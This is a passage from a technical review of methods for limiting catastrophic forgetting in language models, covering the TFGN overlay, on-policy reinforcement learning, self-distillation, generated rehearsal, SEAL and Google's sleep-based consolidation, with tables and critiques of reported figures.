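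Because the measure uses the absolute value, 0.7 can mean either that two gradients help each other or that they interfere. JavaScript performance improved after Python training, which suggests that this overlap was helpful.

Ganguli did not measure the baselines' gradients, arguing that the protection applies only to TFGN's own trainable weights. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the separation the overlay creates, because gradients from Chinese and Python text might be nearly perpendicular in an ordinary model too.

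The experiments also don't show how many domains a model could separate, since the longest sequence has only six. Ganguli estimates that a model of Llama's width could separate tens of thousands, because a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. He doesn't give the exact formula behind the estimate.

### Inconsistent figures and a secret method

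Several of TFGN's forgetting scores do not follow from the perplexities printed next to them. In all three GPT-2 runs, Chinese perplexity stays exactly the same during the final phase, yet the tables list 19% to 23% forgetting. For GPT-2 Medium trained from a random start, the final Chinese perplexity is 22.0 in the text, which matches the listed forgetting, but 18.4 in the table. The last row of that table is probably a copy of the row above it with a new JavaScript value.

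| Backward transfer of the TFGN models | As reported | Average of the values listed for each domain | Calculated from the printed perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, random start | −0.109 | −0.065 | −0.015 |
| GPT-2 Medium, random start | −0.083 | −0.052 | −0.020 |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | −0.135 | −0.148 | −0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random start | −0.095 | −0.095 | −0.120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | −0.007 | −0.007 | −0.007 |

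The errors do not consistently favor TFGN. For the GPT-2 models, the printed perplexities imply less forgetting than Ganguli reports. The errors also don't help TFGN in the comparison with LoRA, because if the listed forgetting values are correct, the true final perplexities are higher than those in the table. The figures for pretrained Llama and for the baselines are each internally consistent.

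Each result comes from a single run, so there is no estimate of how much the scores vary between random seeds. Ganguli acknowledges that outsiders cannot test the claims from the public paper alone. Ganguli has kept the architecture, code, weights and training settings confidential while patents are pending, and shares them only under a non-disclosure agreement. These settings include the baselines' learning rates, which strongly affect how much a model forgets. No independent replication or detailed critique seems to have appeared since the paper was published in May 2026.

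Ganguli's next goal is a run with about 70 billion parameters. A second run with Llama 3.1 8B would be cheaper and more informative. It would score the model on all six domains before any further training, then train it on the same data with TFGN and with LoRA adapters at several learning rates, and compare how much each version forgot after learning the same amount of Python.

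## Does training on a model's own outputs reduce forgetting?

The methods so far restrict which weights change, or how far. Another approach changes the text that the model learns from. Ordinary fine-tuning, often called supervised fine-tuning, uses answers from someone else, such as a human expert or a stronger model. On-policy training uses answers that the model itself has just generated, and makes the good ones more likely. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the outputs, which here is the model.)

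The source of the training text matters because text that the model finds unlikely produces larger gradients. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.9, the gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of 0.1. If it gave the token a probability of 0.001, the magnitude is 0.999. An expert's answer contains many tokens that the model would rarely have chosen, often only because the style differs, and fine-tuning changes the model to reproduce that style along with the content.

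A model's own answers contain few such tokens, but they teach it nothing by themselves. Averaged over answers $y$ that the model $\pi$ generates for a prompt $x$, the gradient is exactly zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = 0.$$

Training on a model's own answers requires a way to pick out the better ones, which in reinforcement learning is a reward. GRPO, the most common algorithm in these experiments, generates a group of answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes the above-average ones more likely and the rest less likely. In distillation, a teacher model instead supplies its probabilities for every token.

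The model answers only new prompts, so this is not rehearsal of old material, and a strict ban on replay permits it.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to outcomes that are common under $P$. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually changes its value.

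Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, two of them correct. One copy learns from a reward for correct answers, and another learns from an expert who always writes answer B.

| Probability | Original model | After reward | After copying the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.40 | 0.792 | 0.005 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.985 |
| C (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.61 nats | 3.48 nats |

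Both copies are now right 99% of the time, but the second has moved more than twice as far from the original because it also dropped a correct answer. The first kept the original 4:1 ratio between A and B, and no other distribution with 99% success is closer to the original.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this distance determines how much a model forgets. They trained the chat model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and chemistry, they used worked answers from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

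The comparison covered dozens of models trained with different settings, so that the result would not depend on one lucky learning rate. It used the best tradeoffs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping its scores on six benchmarks of general ability. Those scores hardly changed when models learned the task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the benchmarks. The same pattern appeared in a robot-control model with seven billion parameters that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on drawers.

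To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a network small enough to train about 500 times with each method. It first learned to recognize digits and clothing from 500 images of each. It then trained only on digits, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so 4 was an acceptable answer for an image of an 8. They measured forgetting on the clothing images. When they plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task, the runs from both methods fell on one curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%, even when weighted by Fisher scores as in elastic weight consolidation. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

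The correlation between forgetting and distance from the original network could have some other cause, so RL's Razor also tested it with an experiment. The experiment used ordinary supervised training on the fully correct labels closest to what the original network would have said. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't seem to protect against forgetting in any special way. It tends to find solutions close to the original network, and supervised learning can do the same with the right data. The paper's title refers to this preference for the closest solution.

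Song Lai and others had suggested that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it also trains the model on wrong answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this on the chemistry task with four methods, one for each combination of answer source (the model itself or an external source) and whether training included wrong answers. The two methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they included wrong answers.

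The paper also proves that reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward converges to the fully successful model closest to the starting model, but the proof assumes that the family of possible models is convex, which is generally not true of neural networks. The paper does not explain why moving far from the starting model on a new task should damage performance on old ones.

### Retaining by Doing

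*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage in four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model learned to follow precise instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). Llama 3.3 70B generated the answers for supervised training, and only correct ones were kept. In the table, "gain" is the improvement on the new task and "drop" is the average decline on the others, which include mathematics and two safety tests.

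| Percentage points | IFEval: gain | IFEval: drop | MMLU: gain | MMLU: drop | Countdown: gain | Countdown: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On Countdown, GRPO learned more than supervised training and forgot less, so slow learning cannot explain its retention there. On IFEval, however, GRPO learned less. Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting in supervised training, but the model then did not reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

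Some of the drops in score after supervised training are so large that they probably reflect a change in how the model responds more than lost knowledge. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, the Llama model's answers beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 0.0% after supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, and 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzles.

Chen, Razin and colleagues then removed parts of GRPO to see which one mattered. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, learned less but usually forgot just as little. This left training on fresh answers from the current model as the likely explanation. The answers did not have to be new at every step. When the model generated a set at the start of each pass through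 the data and trained on the correct ones with a supervised loss, it matched ordinary supervised training on the new task with little or no forgetting. This takes less computation than generating new answers at every step.

### Two explanations for the same result

Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute the advantage to the direction of the KL divergence. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, supervised training samples from the target distribution, while reinforcement learning samples from the model being trained. Supervised training pushes the model to cover everything in the target, whereas reinforcement learning lets it move toward one good region and leave the rest alone.

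Reinforcement learning abandoned old abilities in the simplest simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, as one might expect. They represented a model as a single bell curve that had to move toward a new target. When both methods had learned equally well, the supervised version had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge and the reinforcement version 0.70. They then gave the model two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a rough version of the new skill. The supervised version lost 0.12 of the overlap, while the reinforcement version moved only the new-skill curve and left the old-knowledge curve almost intact. A language model is surely closer to the two-curve case. But when they placed the target farther from the model's rough version of the skill, the reinforcement version began to lose old knowledge too.

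They also dispute that distance from the original model determines forgetting. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52 across their smaller models, tasks and methods. GRPO had the smallest distances and the least forgetting, but among the supervised methods, a larger distance sometimes came with less forgetting. For example, one Llama model trained on MMLU lost 34.6 points at a distance of 39 and 28.9 points at a distance of 48.

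This is a harsh test of the claim in *RL's Razor*, which concerns runs on a single new task. Distances on different tasks are hard to compare, since long answers can accumulate more divergence than short ones. Chen, Razin and colleagues also estimated each distance from only 100 examples. Still, the reversals within one task suggest that distance does not fully predict forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports the same for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, where reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits but learned more slowly.

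According to the theory in *RL's Razor*, a model that trains on its own correct answers, all generated before training starts, should forget little, because those answers come from the successful distribution closest to the original model. In Chen, Razin and colleagues' experiments, however, a model trained this way forgot badly. A likely reason is that it saw at most five answers per prompt, twice each, and learned those particular answers instead of the distribution behind them. Consistent with this, the smallest Llama model moved 52 nats from its starting point on IFEval with the fixed answers, compared with 2.6 with GRPO. Sampling new answers during training, as GRPO does, prevents this memorization because there is no fixed set of answers to memorize.

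### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and many useful tasks have no automatic way to check an answer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward with demonstrations. Its method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), relies on a model's ability to do a task better after seeing an example in its prompt.

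The same model plays two roles. The student sees only the question. The teacher sees the question and an expert's response to it, followed by an instruction to answer in its own words. For each question, the student writes an answer. The trainer then runs the teacher over that answer and records, at every position, which next token the teacher would have preferred. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's:

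$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x, c, y_{<t})\right).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ the demonstration, $y_{<t}$ the student's answer so far, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ the weights of the student and teacher. If the student makes a mistake partway through its answer, the teacher shows how to continue from there, which a demonstration alone cannot do because the expert never made that mistake.

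In practice, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues got better results when they swapped the two distributions in the KL divergence. This weakens the case that the direction of the divergence explains the low forgetting. It suggests that forgetting depends more on which model generates the text, or on how close the teacher is to the student.

The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. After each step,

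$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\phi,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.02, half of the teacher's old weights have faded after about 34 steps. A teacher that never changed was stable but did not benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable, because the teacher copied small random changes and reinforced them.

SDFT works only if the teacher is good at the task and still resembles the original model. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues checked both with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on requests that required a software tool. The model chose the right call for 42% of requests without a demonstration and 100% with one. Because the prompt contained the answer, which could explain the perfect score, they also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's distance from the original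 model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The teacher was measured before any training, so 0.68 nats is the distance to SDFT's target, not the distance the finished student moved.

### What self-distillation learned and kept

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on each of three skills. One of the comparison methods, "re-invocation", starts with supervised fine-tuning, then trains the model to learn from its original version on general prompts.

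| Accuracy | Chemistry: new | Chemistry: old | Tools: new | Tools: old | Medicine: new | Medicine: old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1% | 65.5% | 42.9% | 65.5% | 30.1% | 65.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2% | 53.4% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 35.5% | 60.2% |
| With re-invocation | 66.0% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 35.6% | 62.6% |
| SDFT | 70.2% | 64.5% | 70.6% | 65.4% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

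SDFT learned the most, and its average score on the old tasks fell by at most one point. As elsewhere, some individual scores changed more than the average. After the chemistry training, the model's instruction-following score fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, while its programming score rose by three points. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the instruction-following score much further, to 35.3%.

They then trained one model on all three skills in turn. With SDFT, the model improved at each new skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next began. The sequence has only three short phases, but it tests continual learning directly, which neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* does.

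When the student trained on a fixed set of answers written by the same teacher, it did better than with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than with SDFT, so the quality of the teacher does not explain all of SDFT's advantage.

In another experiment, the model learned new facts about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. The source was about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about them, and the resulting training set was roughly five times as large as the articles.

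| Correct answers | Direct questions, all details right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025. SDFT's teacher saw both the article and the answer. When the teacher saw only the article, the score on direct questions fell from 89% to 75%. These scores measure what the model learned, so they don't show whether it kept its older knowledge.

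SDFT works better with larger models, since small models learn less from examples in a prompt. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but scored four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion.

SDFT also helped Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes out its reasoning, learn medicine from demonstrations that contained no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shortened the model's answers and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT kept most of their length and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

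SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. The student model can also learn unwanted patterns, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when it has been given no text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues suppress this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, which they call a heuristic fix. SDFT also works less well when the model's behavior has to change a lot. They found it hard, for example, to turn an ordinary model into one that reasons step by step.

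### When self-distillation goes wrong

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested SDPO, a method closely related to SDFT in which the teacher sees feedback or a correct solution. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With a frozen teacher, SDPO at first learned faster than GRPO, scoring 56.4% on competition mathematics compared with GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, barely above the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, far below the original 48.9%. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step, the model collapsed in the third phase and scored near zero from then on. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

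They trace the problem to the teacher's extra information. In the three-answer example, a teacher that has seen answer B favors B even though A is just as good. If it gives B a probability of 0.60 and A 0.39, the student ends up 1.79 nats from the original, when 1.61 would have been enough. Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove that matching such a teacher moves the student at least as far from the original as the closest equally successful model is, and usually farther. The student then picks up the teacher's tendencies at every token, and a teacher that closely tracks the student picks them up in turn.

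However, the comparison is flawed because SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, and each of its training steps used 32 questions, against 8 for GRPO. Learning rates strongly affect forgetting, so the higher rate may have caused some of SDPO's damage. SDPO's developers recommended these rates, so the experiment still shows what happens when someone follows the published recipe. SDFT might perform differently on the same four tasks.

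Some of the forgetting was avoidable. When the model was trained only on mathematics, replacing the 5% teacher with one that stayed frozen for ten steps and then moved 40% of the way toward the student raised the average score on five tests from 65.3% to 71.8%. Averaging the finished model's weights with its original weights also helped and required no old data, but it lowered mathematics performance somewhat.

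Training on mathematics lowered scores on science questions and logic puzzles but did little harm to performance on tasks very similar to or very different from mathematics. This pattern resembles a result Goldfarb and colleagues derived for linear models, in which forgetting is greatest when tasks are moderately similar.

Other work tries to limit the teacher's influence. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that plain SDFT maximizes plasticity because it uses the teacher's full distribution as the target at every token, and proposes a target that moves only part of the way toward that distribution. In the small numerical experiments of *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a hint changed the teacher only at the step where the student went wrong. In this setting, self-distillation preserved earlier tasks that supervised training quickly lost.

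### Reinforcement learning forgets too

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge the optimistic results in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They argue that earlier tests used material the models already knew, which makes forgetting look milder. They therefore assembled five recent tasks that combine images and text, including navigation, geometry and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them one after another.

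| Average accuracy | Each task just after training on it | All five at the end | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 59.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO, their method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

GRPO lost 11 points and GSPO lost 14, about half to two-thirds of what supervised training lost. Reinforcement learning therefore still caused less forgetting, but it fell well short of preventing it.

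Luo, Wang and colleagues blame a mismatch in what the usual penalty measures. GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, but it measures the drift on the current task. They show that what limits forgetting is drift on the old ones. If each answer has up to $H$ tokens and the reward ranges from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{loss of reward on an old task} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}},$$

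where $\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average drift per token on that task. The guarantee is loose. With 500 tokens and a drift of only 0.001 nats per token, it still allows a loss of 50 points.

This is a fair objection to using the penalty to prevent forgetting, but it does not refute *RL's Razor*, whose main experiments used no such penalty. Drift on the new task can predict forgetting across many runs even if penalizing that drift prevents little forgetting. The prediction should become less accurate as the tasks become less similar, because a model's behavior on one task, such as writing Python, is then a weaker guide to its behavior on another, such as writing prose.

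CPO keeps no examples from old tasks, so it cannot measure drift on them directly. It marks the weights that changed most during each task and discourages further changes to them, much as ELLA does. Marking weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. CPO also needs to know when each task ends.

Reinforcement learning may cause more forgetting in models that handle images. *CFA* reports that four text-only models forgot much less under reinforcement learning than the vision-language models in the same study. One of the text-only models refused 98.3% of harmful requests both before and after training on school mathematics. This is consistent with the four text-only phases in which the GRPO-trained model scored higher than the original.

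Models can forget without training on a new task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that models trained for a long time on one fixed set of prompts lose the ability to solve problems they had already solved. The answers a model trains on change as the model changes, so its training data shifts even when the prompts stay the same. Replaying the model's earlier successful answers reduced the forgetting, but this requires a replay buffer.

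### From prompts to raw text

On-policy methods do without old data, but they rely on other kinds of help.

| Method | Needed with each new prompt | Who writes the training answers | Task boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | A way to check the answer | Current model | Not needed |
| Supervised training on fresh answers | A way to check the answer | Model at the start of each pass | Not needed |
| SDFT | A demonstration | Current model | Not needed |
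| CPO | A way to check the answer | Current model | Needed |

The first three algorithms can be task-free, but the experiments were not. Researchers chose one dataset per phase, wrote or collected suitable prompts, and often tuned the settings for each task. A stream of mixed user requests would not come with separate datasets, prepared prompts, or settings tuned for each task.

Raw text is a bigger problem because a news article, for example, comes with no question or reward, and the model cannot discover its contents by guessing. Suppose a model gives the correct date of an earthquake a probability of one in 10,000. If it generates 64 answers, the chance that at least one is right is 0.6%. Otherwise, every answer earns the same reward, and the model learns nothing from GRPO.

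Self-distillation avoids this because the teacher is given the article. But in the disasters experiment, someone still had to turn the articles into questions, and supervised fine-tuning on those questions was enough to get most of the benefit over plain next-token training. At the same ratio of questions to text, a phase of a billion tokens would need about five billion tokens of questions and answers, and the student would have to generate its own answer to each question. Google's sleep method, covered in the next section, also uses on-policy distillation.

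## Can a model generate its own rehearsal or store what it reads in its weights?

On-policy methods generate answers only to new prompts. In generated rehearsal, a model writes imitations of its old training data, which the trainer mixes into the new data. In other systems, the model rewrites the new material in a form that is easier to learn or moves it in stages from its context into its weights.

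### Imitating the old data

In 1995, Anthony Robins fed random inputs to a small network, recorded its outputs and mixed these pairs into later training, a technique he called pseudorehearsal. A language model can write plausible examples, so it doesn't need random inputs.

LAMOL, which Fan-Keng Sun, Cheng-Hao Ho and Hung-yi Lee introduced in 2019, trains a GPT-2 model to do two things with each example. The model learns to answer a question about a text, and it learns to write the entire example, including the text and the question, after a special marker:

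$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{example}} .$$

Before a new task begins, the trainer gives the model only the marker and collects the examples it writes. With a fifth as many generated examples as new ones, GPT-2 learned five different language tasks in a row and scored 2% to 3% below a model trained on all of them together.

Self-synthesized rehearsal, which Jianheng Huang and others proposed in 2024, uses two versions of a larger model to generate rehearsal data. The original version writes new prompts modeled on a few examples, which someone still has to supply. The latest version, which has been trained on the tasks added since then, answers the prompts, and the trainer keeps a varied selection.

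Both methods differ from ordinary replay only in where the text comes from, so a strict ban on replay rules them out. Generated examples, like stored ones, let the trainer correct damage to old abilities, which probably explains why they helped so much in the combination that Zhang and colleagues tested on 100 tasks. Both methods usually need a task boundary, because the model has to write the examples before the new training phase damages its ability to write them.

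Generated examples contain only what the model has retained and is likely to generate, whereas stored examples don't change. Suppose the first word of a generated document determines its subject, and the model assigns a probability of 90% to a common subject and 10% to a rare one. Trainers often sample at a temperature below 1 to get cleaner text. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which cuts the rare subject's share from 10% to 1.2%.

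Errors can also accumulate, because each round of examples comes from a model that trained on the previous round. If every round preserved 95% of the facts covered by rehearsal, about 60% would remain after ten rounds. In addition, a few million generated tokens can rehearse only a small part of the trillions of tokens that a released model trained on.

### Keeping procedures instead of examples

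*Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes Skill Schema Transport (SST), a method that keeps a written list of procedures instead of old examples or imitations of them. The entry for solving equations gives the goal, the kinds of problem it suits, the steps (rewrite the relation, substitute or factor, solve, check the constraints) and common mistakes such as sign errors.

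At the start of each phase, the model turns every worked solution in the new data into a procedure of this kind. If the list already contains a close match, the trainer adds that match to the prompt with the problem. Otherwise, the trainer adds the new procedure, which can join the list once at least two examples support it. The model then trains only on the reference answer. During testing, the model sees only the problem, so any benefit must come from the weights.

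The aim is to connect unfamiliar problems to steps the model already knows, so that its shared weights need to change less. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for small updates under simplifying assumptions, but note that ordinary training may not find the solution that changes the weights least.

They trained two chat models with three billion parameters on algebra, counting and probability, geometry, and intermediate algebra, in that order. "Forgetting" in the table is the drop from a subject's best score to its final score, averaged over the first three subjects.

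| | Qwen: original | Qwen: ordinary training | Qwen: SST | Llama: original | Llama: ordinary training | Llama: SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four subjects, final average | 26.3% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 8.7% | 20.3% | 22.8% |
| Forgetting, in points | – | 42.4 | 7.1 | – | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.0% | 7.6% | 39.2% | 67.5% | 46.4% | 61.8% |
| Five general tests, average | 74.8% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 74.3% | 69.3% | 72.3% |

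The paper's most striking result is that Qwen's forgetting fell from 42.4 points to 7.1. Even so, training left the model's average score lower than it was originally, and only the last subject ended above its original score.

The forgetting figure of 42.4 is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. After ordinary training, the model averaged 22% on the first three subjects, so its best scores on them must have averaged about 64%, compared with 36% for SST. Either ordinary training at first taught the model far more than SST did, or the forgetting figure is wrong. An error seems more likely, because when Liu and colleagues trained on one subject at a time, SST gained about as much as ordinary training or more. The Llama results don't have this problem, and they show a modest improvement.

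In a second sequence, the models learned by reinforcement learning to do household tasks in a text game, shop on a website and answer questions by searching. Forgetting was below 1.5 points even without SST. SST raised the final average from 73.0% to 78.8% for Qwen and from 74.5% to 77.8% for Llama, so here it mainly helped the models learn the tasks.

SST complies with a strict ban on replay, although its list is derived from old solutions and could contain traces of them. The method needs task boundaries, and the mathematics version also needs worked solutions. It is poorly suited to learning facts, because a procedure can help a model solve a new equation but can't help it work out when someone was born.

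### Training data that a model writes for itself

A language model learns little from seeing a fact stated once. According to *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2025), a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. Repeating the same sentence is a poor substitute. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), Qwen3 models learned twenty facts one after another. With every training method tested, varied examples helped the models use a new fact in unseen questions more than repetition did.

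*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model writes the variations itself. The model reads a passage and lists its implications, which the paper calls a self-edit. The trainer fits a LoRA adapter to this list, then asks the model questions about the passage without showing it.

SEAL improves the lists with two rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The trainer tries every self-edit in three separate training runs, keeps the one that led to the best answers for each passage, and fine-tunes the model to write more like it. A round requires 750 small training runs and takes about six hours on two GPUs.

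The test passages come from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs with questions.

| Correct answers without the passage | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Trained on the passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With implications from the same model, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
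| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the bare text barely helped. Training on SEAL's own implications worked slightly better than training on those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, with one passage and clearly better with 200. SEAL still got more than half of the questions wrong, although Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the original model can understand the passages when they are in its prompt.

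The 200 passages went into a single training run, so that test doesn't measure forgetting between updates. In a separate experiment, the model was updated on eight passages in turn and retested on the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually as updates accumulated but did not collapse. The decline is unsurprising because each self-edit covers only the new passage and SEAL's reward does not discourage damage to older knowledge.

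They suggest adding such a penalty to the reward. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) does this with a reward that increases as the model learns more from the current text and decreases as it drifts on texts it has already absorbed. The model also learns where in its weights to make each update. Measuring the drift presumably requires the earlier texts while the model is learning how to update itself, though later updates may not need them. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) instead uses a form of distillation related to SDFT to add knowledge from new documents while preserving skills such as instruction following.

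SEAL's reinforcement learning also needs questions and answers for every passage, which a stream of raw text doesn't provide. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

### Layers that update at different rates

SEAL writes each passage directly into the weights. Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and others at Google proposed in 2025, adds intermediate stages. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) explains why. An ordinary language model has two kinds of memory. Attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, holds the current context and loses it when the context ends. The feed-forward blocks hold what the model learned in training and stay fixed afterward. Because nothing moves from the first to the second, the paper compares the model to a person with anterograde amnesia,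 who keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones.

Hope, an architecture based on Nested Learning, replaces the fixed feed-forward block with a chain of blocks that continue to learn at different rates. Block $\ell$ collects gradients for $C_\ell$ steps and then applies them all at once:

$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \sum_{t=i-C_\ell}^{i} \eta_t\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_\ell; x_t) \qquad \text{when } i \text{ is a multiple of } C_\ell .$$

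When the blocks update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the fastest changes ten times for every change in the slowest. The fast block adapts quickly to recent text, and the slow one responds to longer stretches. The schedule depends only on a step counter, so it needs no task labels or boundaries.

Slow updates alone do not protect old knowledge. The formula sums all the gradients since the last update, so at the same learning rate, one large step moves the weights roughly as far as many small ones. A long run of Python would therefore still change the slow block, but later. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that the design postpones forgetting and that forgetting can still happen when the blocks' update times coincide, as all three do at step 10,000 in this example.

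### Moving knowledge during sleep

Their remedy is a sleep phase, in which the model takes in little or no new data and consolidates what it recently learned. *The sleep framework*, a Google Research post by two of the paper's authors, announced it on 27 October 2026, though a version of the paper had been public since September 2025.

Sleep begins just before a fast block is due to change. The trainer computes the block's update but does not apply it yet. It then activates a small set of weights, a low-rank "expert", in the next slower block. Each block contains several experts and a router. In practice, the weights exist from the start, but a mask keeps them inactive until they are needed.

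The next step is distillation, in which the teacher is the model as it was before the update and the student has the fast block's new weights and the new expert. The trainer adjusts only the new expert until the student behaves like the teacher, so that the expert takes over whatever the fast block is about to lose. The trainer then applies the update and clears any experts that the fast block gained in earlier sleeps. The paper calls this knowledge seeding and describes it as distilling a smaller self into a larger one, because the student has more active weights than the teacher.

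The distillation is partly on-policy, with the teacher scoring text that the student writes. Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained this way had the teacher's knowledge but still imitated it poorly, so they added a reward. The student sees the beginning of a text written by the teacher and has to continue it:

$$r = \gamma\,r_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{wording}} .$$

The first term is 1 if a separate model judges that the two continuations mean the same, and 0 otherwise. The second term is 1 minus the ratio of the number of edits needed to turn one continuation into the other to the length of the longer one. If two continuations of 100 tokens are 20 edits apart, the second term is 0.8. It drops to 0 beyond a set number of edits.

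The second stage, dreaming, extends SEAL. The model writes several training texts about material in its context. Meanwhile, the router also switches on a random expert to mix in unrelated knowledge. The trainer keeps the texts with the highest gradient-based scores, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. It then rewards the model for texts that improved a copy's performance on a test. The paper says dreaming works without human supervision, although someone has to supply the test.

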